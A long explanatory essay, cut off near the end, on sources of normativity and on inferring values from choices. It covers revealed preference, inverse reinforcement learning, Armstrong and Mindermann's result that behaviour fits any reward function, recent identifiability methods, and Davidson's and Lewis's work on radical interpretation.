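# Sources of normativity and inferring values from observed choices

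## What does inferring values from choices involve, and what is a source of reasons?

Inferring values from choices means working out what a person cares about from what they do when they could have done something else. People do this daily with friends and strangers. Economists do it with purchases, and machine learning researchers have built methods that do it with recordings of behaviour. Philosophers working in metaethics (the study of what moral and other normative claims are about) and the philosophy of action disagree about what makes a consideration a reason to do something, and it is not obvious whether someone can infer values from choices without taking a position on this.

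Suppose a woman takes over the shopping for her elderly father. For years she has watched him pick ordinary tinned soup from a shelf that also held a low-salt version at the same price, and she concludes that he values the salty taste. This is a conclusion about what moves him, and she could be wrong, since he may simply reach for the tin he knows or may never have noticed the other one. But to write the shopping list, she needs to find out what there is reason to buy for him. His doctor has warned him about his blood pressure, and she couldn't decide which tin to buy from even a perfect explanation of his past choices alone. The everyday inference therefore contains two tasks, finding out what moves a person and finding out what there is reason to do for or with that person, and people move from one to the other without noticing.

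In economics, a person's revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what the person chose when the other options were available. The father's revealed preference is for ordinary soup over low-salt soup. This ranking doesn't show why he chooses as he does, and he could have it without ever having thought about soup.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods, aims to infer more than a ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numerical worth to states or actions, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function, which is meant to represent what the agent is after. An agent's policy is the rule that specifies what it does in each situation. The father's policy is roughly "take the ordinary tin whenever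 both are there". A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If the father compares the tins and takes the one with the higher reward, his policy indicates that ordinary soup has the higher reward. If he takes whatever stands at eye level, the same policy is compatible with a higher reward for the other tin. His daughter sees only which tins leave the shelf, so she has to rely on something else to separate his reward function from his planner. Even if she separates them correctly, a high number in a reward function is not, without further argument, a reason for her or anyone else to do anything.

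### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

The word "reason" has a different sense in each of the two tasks. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason would still exist, but it would not have motivated her. Someone who knew only that a Chancellor had introduced the tax could not tell which of these reasons had motivated her.

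Normative reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What a person ought to do depends on the relative weight of these reasons. A choice therefore shows at most the result of the chooser's weighing. The father may well have had a reason to take the low-salt tin, and even recognised it, every time he took the other one.

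Motivating reasons, in this usage, are not desires or feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but the reason he acts on is the supposed infidelity itself. His jealousy also helps explain the killing, but it is not a consideration he reasons from. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of action, often following Donald Davidson, identified motivating reasons with mental states, but that is now a minority view. The distinction matters for inference because neither a desire nor a number in a reward function is a motivating reason in this sense. To know her father's motivating reason, the daughter would have to know what he thought counted in the soup's favor, such as that it tastes better or that his late wife always bought it.

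### Source, bearers and nature

Knowing that a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action does not tell us why any consideration does. This is the question of source, and the philosopher Ruth Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, separates it from two neighbours. Her example is pain. Suppose the fact that an experience is painful gives you a reason to avoid it. We can then ask:

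- In virtue of what does that fact have the force of a reason? This is the question of the *source* of normativity.
- Is it really the painfulness that provides the reason, or is it your desire not to be in pain? This is the question of the *bearers* of normativity, the considerations that ultimately provide reasons.
- What kind of force is it? It might be a force of justification that nothing else can explain, or a motivational force, or a force of the will. This is the question of the *nature* of normativity.

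Answers to the three questions tend to cluster. Chang associates Plato with irreducible normative facts as both bearers and source, Hume with desires, and Kant with the will. But she insists that the questions are logically distinct, so their answers don't have to be combined in these ways.

An example from Mark Schroeder, who defends a desire-based theory, shows how the bearer of a reason (the fact that is the reason) can differ from its source. Ronnie wants to dance, and there will be dancing at the party. On Schroeder's theory, the reason for Ronnie to go is the fact that there will be dancing, and his desire makes that fact a reason for him. The theory could be true even if Ronnie never thinks about his own desires when he deliberates about the party. An observer who discovers that Ronnie loves dancing would then have found the source of his reason, but would also need to know about the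 party to find the reason itself.

In a later paper, *Grounding practical normativity*, Chang (2013) distinguishes the source of a reason, which is what makes it a reason, from its cause and from the general principle it falls under. For example, the fact that something hurts Jane falls under a principle against hurting people unnecessarily, but that principle is not the source of the reason. Similarly, a theory on which we should maximise happiness may identify which reasons we have without explaining what makes them reasons.

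The exclusion most relevant to choices concerns facts that merely vary together. Suppose God's commands are the source of morality. Then the commands and the moral facts vary together, but the commands explain the moral facts and not the reverse. Data about choices primarily show correlations. If people mostly avoid what they have reason to avoid, their avoidance will be correlated with their reasons whether those reasons come from desire, from the will or from neither. The correlation may be excellent evidence about which reasons people have, but it cannot settle where those reasons come from.

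### Three answers

On the Humean view, considerations are reasons because of their relation to the agent's desires or dispositions. Chang calls this normative internalism, on which the source of reasons lies inside us, in states that we mostly find ourselves in rather than choose. Pain gives you a reason to avoid it because you want to avoid pain, or would want to if you were fully informed. It might also give you a reason less directly, because you want to finish a paper and the pain would distract you. Chang counts Hume, Bernard Williams, Peter Railton, Michael Smith and Schroeder among the view's holders, though they form a loose group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, *Reasons for Action* (2008), it is controversial whether Hume held the theory named after him. Smith calls his own version anti-Humean because he expects fully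 informed agents who resolve the conflicts among their desires to end up with the same desires, wherever they began.

Voluntarism also puts the source inside the agent, but in something the agent actively does, such as willing or endorsing. If you will a principle of avoiding pain, the fact that something hurts can thereby become a reason for you. The modern version descends from Kant, and its best-known contemporary defender is Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*. Human beings, she argues, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. They have a reason if the desire survives that scrutiny. What survives depends on a person's practical identity, by which Korsgaard means a description under which the person values herself, such as friend, parent or adherent of a religion. Chang adds that an act of will might create a reason in roughly the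 way that parents who name a baby Winston make it true that his name is Winston. (In her own theory the will creates only some of our reasons.)

Externalism is the view that some considerations are reasons as an irreducible normative fact, whatever the agent wants or wills. According to some externalists, pain gives you a reason to avoid it, and no further fact makes this so. Chang compares this to an electron's negative charge, where one might say that explanation has come to an end. Other externalists appeal to the further normative fact that pain is bad. Many externalists regard the question of source as illegitimate, but Chang replies that they still have an answer to it, if a degenerate one, since they locate the source in the normative facts themselves. Externalists include Samuel Clarke, Henry Sidgwick, W. D. Ross, Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon.

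These labels are Chang's, or close to hers, and they do not match those in Korsgaard's lectures. Korsgaard uses "voluntarism" for the view of Hobbes and Pufendorf, who derived obligation from the command of a lawgiver with authority over us. She classes her own position as "the appeal to autonomy", and she calls realism what Chang calls externalism. Both use the phrase "reflective endorsement", but Korsgaard means the approach of Hume and Williams, while Chang means an activity of the will.

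### What "externalism" does not mean

Philosophers also use "externalism" for a thesis about moral judgement. According to the encyclopedia article *Internalism and Externalism in Ethics*, internalists hold that a moral judgement can be enough to motivate action, while externalists hold that the motive comes from elsewhere and need not accompany the judgement. This dispute is about the psychology of moral judgement, and an externalist about the source of reasons can take either side. She may think that everyone has a reason not to be cruel, whatever they want, and also that anyone who sincerely judges cruelty wrong feels some pull to avoid it.

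Bernard Williams's contrast in *Internal and external reasons* (1979) is a closer match, but only a partial one. Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the sentence "A has a reason to do X". On the internal interpretation, the sentence is false unless sound deliberation connects X with something in A's existing motivations, which he takes broadly to include personal loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. The external interpretation has no such condition. His example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would still say he has a reason to enlist even if they learned that nothing in his motivations could lead him to do so, so they must mean it externally.

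Williams's condition links reasons to motivation, but this link can be explained in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internal and external reasons notes that we might have reasons because we have certain motivations, or have the motivations because we have the reasons. Korsgaard accepts a link of this general kind, holding that a reason must be able to motivate a rational agent. But she explains it by the principles that make up an agent's practical identity, so she is an internalist about the link and a voluntarist about the source. Even some source externalists accept a connection between reasons and agents. Chang notes that, for Joseph Raz, something counts as a reason only if a rational agent could recognise it and respond to it. Raz still holds that reasons come from normative facts.

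### Two senses of "presuppose"

Someone who claims that inference from choices presupposes an account of reasons may mean that the inference is impossible without one. The daughter cannot infer from the tins her father chooses that he likes salt unless she assumes something about how his choices relate to his aims. If she wants to know his motivating reason, she may have to assume more. On an influential view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates from Davidson, a person who acts for a reason must see something in favour of the action. If so, attributing a motivating reason to him would involve attributing a view about normative reasons. But she would not need an account of the source of those reasons. She can suppose that her father counts good taste in a soup's favour, and agree with him, without having an opinion about whether taste counts because he wants it,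 because he endorses wanting it, or as a plain normative fact.

The claim may instead be that the *result* is unusable without an account of reasons. Suppose she has established beyond doubt that her father likes salt. A Humean would say she may have found what gives him a reason to eat the ordinary soup, though she should check what he would want if he took in the doctor's warning. A voluntarist would ask whether he endorses the liking or regards it as a weakness. An externalist would ask what his choices show about what is in fact worth having, and would weigh his enjoyment against his health. The three disagree about whether she should be trying to infer a desire, a commitment of the will or a normative fact.

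Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps purely psychological assumptions are enough to identify what the father likes, and the difficulty arises only when his daughter has to decide what to buy. Or perhaps no one can attribute desires to him without treating him as largely reasonable, yet a supermarket can use those desires to forecast its soup sales without any view about what he ought to eat. The two claims therefore need different arguments. A proof that the same behaviour fits many reward functions bears on whether his desires can be inferred from his choices. It wouldn't help the daughter decide what to buy, since she could know her father's reward function exactly and still not know how much weight to give it.

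## How far do choices alone settle what someone values?

In 1948 the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumption based on revealed preference, which did not require measuring the satisfaction people get from what they buy. The theory requires a shopper's purchases to be consistent. If she buys one basket of goods when she could afford a second, she must not buy the second on another day when she could afford the first. The observer also has to assume that she chooses what she prefers from the options available to her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that this is often a tolerable approximation, but they point out that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. For example, overlooking a mate in one does not show that a chess player prefers a longer game.

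When Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they similarly assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal for the reward function they were looking for. They found that even then, more than one reward function fits. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because every action earns the same reward, and there is usually a large set of less trivial reward functions that fit as well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its alternatives. This makes the problem easy to compute, but it is a heuristic, and it can make someone who is nearly indifferent between two routes to work appear to care a great deal about which one they take.

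Economists face almost the same problem when they estimate what people want from a series of choices, such as when to trade in a car. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that each starts by assuming people maximise the reward they expect, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Because people choose differently in what looks like the same situation, most models treat choice as probabilistic, with an option becoming more likely as its value rises relative to the others. Economists attribute the variation to circumstances that the chooser can see and the observer can't, while some machine learning methods treat it as error, but both assume that people tend to choose what they value. In some settings this works well enough to be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers'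 route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Two ambiguities that rational choice leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann, following Amin and Singh (2016), distinguish two ways the reward function can remain uncertain even if the agent is rational.

One concerns the numbers used to represent it. If the father in the soup aisle assigns 2 to ordinary soup and 1 to low-salt soup, he will take the same tin as if he assigned 20 and 10, or 102 and 101. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves his ranking alone. This is harmless for anyone who wants to know what he prefers. (It would matter to someone who wanted to compare how strongly he and his daughter feel about soup.)

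The other ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. A man who walks to work along a canal every morning may enjoy the canal, or it may just be the quickest way. If the city opens a quicker street, the route he takes on his next few walks will help show which explanation is right.

There is an exact version of this. Let h assign any number whatever to each state, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Now change the reward for each action by adding β times the expected h of the state it leads to and subtracting the h of the state it leaves:

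r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(next state)] − h(s)

Along any path, the amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when he leaves it, so only −h of the starting state remains. That term is the same for every plan he could have followed, so the same behaviour is optimal under r and r′, even though they may look nothing alike. Machine learning researchers call the change from r to r′ potential shaping.

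The cancellation depends on where each action leads. If a bridge closes and the same turn now takes the man somewhere else, the old adjustments no longer cancel, and r and r′ predict different walks, so observing him in new environments helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Rawat and Rust also say that if the ambiguity remains, a self-driving car whose reward function was inferred from city driving may fail on country roads, because the function reflects how city traffic behaves as well as what drivers want.

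### Any reward function fits any behaviour

More observation helps in these cases because the observer can assume that the agent chooses well more often than badly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. People plan badly, forget things and hold false beliefs. Many of these errors are systematic, so they don't average out as noise would. An observer who doesn't know how rational someone is has to infer the reward function and the planner at once.

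Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π. In the soup example, the daughter would know which tin her father would take in any shop, at any price and under any label, so watching him for longer could teach her nothing. She still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible with the policy.

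Their first theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The daughter could reasonably exclude p on the grounds that a process that ignores its input is not planning, but she would be relying on an assumption about what planning is, which she did not get from watching her father.

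Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner with a reward function of zero. The father cares about nothing, and he takes the ordinary tin because that is what he does.
- The greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever he in fact does and 0 to everything else. He wants each thing he does, including the time he picked up dog food by mistake.
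- The anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. Whatever he does now scores −1 and everything else scores 0, so at every step he does the one thing he least wants to do.

The third pair is the second with the signs of both the planner and the reward function reversed, and the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both signs in any compatible pair gives another compatible pair. If a sensible account of the father is that he likes salt and shops competently, then an account on which he hates salt and always shops against his own preferences fits the same behaviour. An observer who applied strict revealed preference and refused to count anything as a mistake would arrive at the second pair.

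Someone who has to act for him without knowing what he values also has no safe policy that does tolerably well whatever his reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a result by Everitt and colleagues. A policy's regret is the difference between the best score available under a reward function and the score the policy gets. Whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

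To see why, take the reward function whose best and worst policies differ most in score, and suppose they score 10 and −10. A helper whose policy scores 4 falls 6 short of the best. But the father's behaviour fits the negative of this reward function just as well. Under the negative, the helper's policy scores −4 and the best possible score is again 10, so the helper falls 14 short. Whatever policy the helper follows, the two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. This is a bound on the worst case, so the helper won't necessarily do badly, but the father's behaviour alone can't rule that out.

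Armstrong also presented the argument informally on the forum LessWrong, using a simple agent whose algorithm is fully known. The agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation, or perhaps the switch changes which of the two it enjoys. All three descriptions fit the algorithm. The appendix to the 2017 paper describes a more familiar case, in which a machine learning system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the product.

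Information about how an agent arrives at a choice can still help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. For this one decision, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other. If an observer could read Alice's thinking as a computer program, the observer could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to know which of the program's variables stands for the cards, and the variables in a human brain aren't labeled.

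### Why simplicity does not help

Results of this form, called "no free lunch" theorems, are common in learning theory. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, yet scientists make good predictions by preferring simple curves. The same preference might pick out the sensible description of the father, if the perverse ones only look simple because nobody has written them out in full.

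Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps.

1. Take any compatible pair, including the sensible one. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy π, and a program needs very few extra instructions to do this. So π is hardly more complex than any pair that generates it.
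2. Given π, a few more instructions build each of the degenerate pairs. For the second pair, for example, the program only has to assign 1 to whatever π prescribes and attach the greedy planner.
3. It follows that each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair there is.

A similar argument shows that negating both parts of a pair adds almost no complexity, so a sensible reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

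These results are proved for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. The condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language meets the condition, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Even a "slight" difference in length has some effect, because under the usual simplicity prior (a rule that gives shorter programs more probability in advance) every extra bit halves the probability. But whether a minus sign adds a bit depends on the language, so it seems a poor basis for deciding whether a man likes salt.

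They also consider some repairs. They sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length changes little. Requiring a simple reward function fails because the zero function is the simplest possible, and requiring a simple planner fails because the greedy planner is simple too. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs. But one could then use the first pair in some situations and the second in others, which would allow any division of complexity between the planner and the reward function.

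Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. They give three reasons. First, a sensible pair has to specify exactly how biased someone is and where. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair would have to include that difference. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that a sensible pair contains information that is not in the policy. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

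The second of these considerations provides most of the support. A detailed list of biases is complex, but so is a complete human policy, and the first consideration leaves open that some undiscovered short procedure could derive the list from the policy. The third, as they say, is indicative and not a proof. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still barely favor the sensible pair, if at all, because that pair would be nearly tied with its own double negative.

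One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that the result mattered less than it seemed, because other assumptions are easy to come by. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this was enough to rule out the account on which he always does what he least wants. Armstrong agreed that a few such examples eliminate many reward functions, including the degenerate ones. But he replied that they don't come close to identifying the right one, because a vast number of less absurd candidates remain, and he thought that adding examples until only the right one was left would amount to writing it by hand. The commenter's test seems to work, but only because he assumes that being stabbed is worse for him than a sandwich, and the theorem shows that this kind of premise is necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises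 normative assumptions and liken the gap they fill to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", although whether they are claims about reasons is a separate question.

### A smoker

A woman lights a cigarette on 73% of evenings. Let D be the reward of smoking minus the reward of not smoking, so that D is positive if she values smoking more. Let b be her degree of rationality, or how strongly her choices follow her reward function. If b is negative, she tends to choose what she values less. Finally, let c be a craving, which pushes her towards smoking whatever she values. Suppose that these combine as follows:

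P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bD + c)))

With c set to zero, this is the standard formula for noisily rational choice between two options. A probability of 0.73 requires bD + c to equal the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1. The data settle nothing else. At least four different women fit them:

| b | D | c | bD + c | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | She values smoking and fairly reliably acts on it. |
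| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | She values smoking twice as much and is half as responsive to what she values. |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | She values not smoking and tends to choose what she values less. |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | She values not smoking, and the craving usually wins. |

Observing her on a thousand more evenings of the same kind would pin down the 73% more precisely but would not rule out any of the four rows. A change in her circumstances is more informative. Suppose the price of cigarettes rises enough to lower the reward of smoking by one unit. The first woman now smokes on 50% of evenings and the second on 62%, while the third, perversely, smokes more often than before, on 88%. The fourth drops to 50%, like the first. Varying the price can therefore reveal b, but it cannot separate what she values from what she craves.

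Even this much depends on knowing how much she values the money. If the price rise costs the second woman two units instead of one, she also drops to smoking on half of her evenings. If the third woman is consistently perverse, so that she dislikes keeping her money as well, the higher price makes smoking one unit *more* attractive to her. Her D rises to 0, so she too smokes on half of her evenings, and she then matches the first woman except that both signs are reversed.

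An observer could try to remove the craving directly, perhaps with a nicotine patch. If the patch removed the fourth woman's craving and did nothing else, she would smoke on only 27% of evenings. But the first woman would also drop to 27% if the patch spoiled her enjoyment and lowered her D from 1 to −1. To interpret the result, the observer must already know whether the patch acts on a craving or on something the woman values. The standard economic model avoids this problem by assuming that influences the observer can't see average out to zero for every option. Here that means setting c to 0, which removes the fourth woman from the table before anyone has looked at the data. Accounts of reasons differ on whether a craving should instead count as part of what she values.

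### What recent methods can recover

Most recent work on identifiability, the study of what even unlimited data could determine, keeps the assumption of noisily rational choice and examines exactly what can be inferred under it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the consequences of actions are fixed, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar theorem and stresses that the limit comes from the model, so a better estimator cannot remove it.

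Researchers get a single answer by adding a normalisation, a rule that picks one reward function from the set that fits the choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also does this. A common normalisation in economics is to treat the reward of one action in each state as known. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. They warn that this kind of assumption is far from innocuous. If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly while its rewards are false and its predictions for new circumstances fail.

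*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for every reward function that would produce a given policy, then narrows the set by preferring those with a sparse or low-rank structure, which is roughly a preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simplicity fails when the planner is also unknown, because a simple but absurd reward function can be combined with an indifferent or perverse planner to explain the same behavior. The 2025 paper rules out such combinations by fixing the planner in advance. Simplicity can therefore help to choose among reward functions once the agent's way of planning has been specified.

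Rawat and Rust observe that few researchers have adapted the methods to agents who may plan badly, even though people are evidently not perfect optimisers (programs such as AlphaZero now beat every human at chess). One exception, a study of professional tennis, reverses the usual problem by assuming the reward function and inferring beliefs. The economists assumed that a server wants only to win the game, inferred what servers believe about where to aim, and attributed their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. The assumption is sensible for tennis, but it would be hard to find an equally safe one about what the smoker wants.

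*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with an upper limit on how far each person falls short of it. The method collects all the reward functions under which everyone's behaviour stays within their limit. Under certain conditions, for instance if the people observed cover enough of the relevant situations between them, this recovers the set of reward functions that would fit an optimal agent, even though none of these people is optimal. But someone has to specify the limits. With a tight limit, the smoker's behaviour would show that she values smoking, but a loose one would also allow reward functions on which she would rather not smoke, and the observer could not tell from her behaviour which limit to use.

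*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids specifying the planner. Its method learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples that include both, and can then handle behaviour that is suboptimal in arbitrary ways. Applying it to smoking would require examples of smokers for whom someone already knew whether they valued smoking. The method therefore replaces the assumption about rationality with the judgement of whoever labelled the examples.

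*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reports that recovering the true reward function exactly can be impossible when several agents respond to one another. Its method aims instead for a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true one. This is a reasonable goal for predicting what the players will do, but it isn't enough for helping them, because reward functions that lead to the same moves can differ on which outcomes are good for the players.

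*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to inferring values in the ordinary sense. Its method learns what each of several named values means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers tested it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a network modelled on Shanghai's roads. The route choices were harder to interpret because the values were correlated, so a driver who served one tended to serve another. The method takes the list of values as given and assumes that agents act mainly on their values and trade them off by fixed weights. If the list for the smoker contained only health and enjoyment, such a method could not represent her craving separately, and would presumably record it as a greater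 weight on enjoyment.

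## What must an interpreter assume about the person being interpreted?

Philosophers of language and mind worked on a harder version of this problem, one that included language, decades before machine learning researchers took it up. They imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a stranger's beliefs, desires or the meanings of their words, and has to work out all three together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this problem from W. V. Quine to Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett.

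Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences the stranger accepts as true and tries to work out what they mean and what he believes. Suppose the stranger shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears (the word is Lewis's, in pig Latin). It might mean that a lion is present, and he has noticed the lion, or it might mean that a zebra is present, and he always mistakes lions for zebras. Both accounts fit what he says, because the odd belief makes up for the odd translation, much as a perverse planner can make up for a reversed reward function. Davidson rules out the zebra account by the principle of charity, under which an interpreter should attribute attitudes that make the stranger largely reasonable. Davidson wants a theory on which the stranger is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" (a phrase Lewis quotes), all by the interpreter's own standards.

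### Everything physical about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a stranger called Karl, including the state of each particle in his brain, his whole history and how he would move in circumstances that never arise. No real investigator could know all this, but Lewis imagines one who does in order to ask how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, to whatever extent they do.

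Even this interpreter needs principles that connect the physical facts with the mental ones. Lewis proposes six, four of which mainly concern Karl's language. The other two bear directly on what he values:

- The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of expected utility, so that Karl does whatever scores best when he weights the value of each outcome by how likely he thinks it is.
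- The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe and to desire what he ought to desire.

The "ought" in the second principle expresses the interpreter's opinion. Lewis anticipates the complaint that it is *only* an opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. His improved version requires that some set of basic values would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his, so the interpreter shouldn't simply attribute her own desires to Karl. The daughter who shops for her father could then accept that they both value good food and a long life, but that he wants ordinary soup while she wants him to have the low-salt kind, because he doesn't believe what the doctor said about salt. Lewis adds that upbringing also affects basic values. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel, for example, so the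 interpreter shouldn't apply the principle too strictly.

### A saucer of mud

An interpreter who used the Rationalization Principle without charity would have far too many interpretations to choose from. The standard example of this problem comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A woman says she wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says she just wants it. Anscombe thinks we cannot yet understand this as wanting, because a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" (quoted in Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable*, 1981). The thing may turn out to lack the good feature he sees in it, but that feature must really be one of the many forms of good. The woman's statement would make sense if the mud reminded her of the river where she grew up.

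Lewis later used the same case to show why an interpretation must do more than fit behaviour. Suppose someone says that the father in the soup aisle ultimately wants a saucer of mud and believes that buying ordinary soup is the way to get one. If he never gets any mud, the interpreter can add that he expects it to come with the next tin. This interpretation fits his behaviour, but it is open to objection because it is unreasonable to want mud for no further purpose, and he has no evidence that soup leads to mud.

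Anscombe's condition applies to each thing a person wants, and a desire that fails it is unintelligible. For Lewis, charity is one consideration among several, so an interpreter could attribute a basic desire for mud if every other interpretation were worse. On both views, an interpreter needs some idea of what is worth wanting before she can say what anyone wants.

### Coherence, psychology and good sense

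One can doubt that interpreters need to assume this much. Pautz gives an example in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of Williams's book. Someone throws a rock at Sally, who lives before the invention of language, and she steps out of its way. On the natural interpretation, she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid the pain of being hit. On a perverse interpretation, she believes it is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and believes that stepping aside will magically make it turn around and do so.

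An interpreter who assumes only that Sally's attitudes are *coherent* cannot exclude the perverse interpretation. Under that interpretation, Sally has an end, acts on a belief about how to achieve it, and has no beliefs that contradict one another.

Suppose the interpreter also assumes some regularities of human psychology, such as that people generally believe what is in plain view and dislike being hit. These easily exclude the perverse interpretation, and they don't seem to involve any opinion about what Sally ought to want. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that his original statement of the problem was too individualistic because it left out others of Karl's kind. But the interpreter can't establish these regularities from film of a thousand people stepping out of the way of rocks, because each of them can also be interpreted perversely. She could begin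 with her own dislike of pain and suppose that people built like her share it, which is close to the crude version of Lewis's charity.

She could also begin with evolution. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that many apparent biases were efficient ways to use limited thinking power in our ancestors' environments. If so, biology could provide information about human planners that doesn't come from anyone's judgement about what is rational. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they point out that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not. Someone who uses contraception, for example, has not necessarily made a mistake about what he wants.

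The strongest assumption is that Sally is *substantively reasonable*, meaning that she mostly responds to the reasons she has. Seeing the rock approach gives her a reason to believe it is approaching, and the fact that it would hurt gives her a reason to want it to miss. She responds to both reasons under the natural interpretation, but under the perverse one she ignores both and also believes in magic.

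Lewis's position is hard to place on this scale because he thinks common-sense psychology has two functions. It implicitly defines belief and desire, so a person's states count as beliefs and desires only if they more or less conform to the theory. It also makes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has states that conform. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that critics often exaggerate how much rationality this involves. Lewis thinks that people forget things, take shortcuts and calculate badly, and that common-sense psychology allows for this. He requires only that they be rational enough to make sense. In a letter Elliott quotes, Lewis calls the theory's distinction between rational and irrational "descriptive". On this account, an interpreter who applies a standard of rationality to Karl is describing him, even if she would use the same standard to advise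 him.

### The case for substantive reasonableness

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), J. Robert G. Williams (not Bernard Williams, who wrote about internal reasons) explicitly includes norms in his account of what makes an interpretation correct. His theory starts with perception, which he explains as one might explain a thermostat. The shape of a thermostat's metal strip represents the room's temperature because the strip's function is to take that shape at that temperature. Similarly, a person's visual states have the function of responding to things such as approaching rocks.

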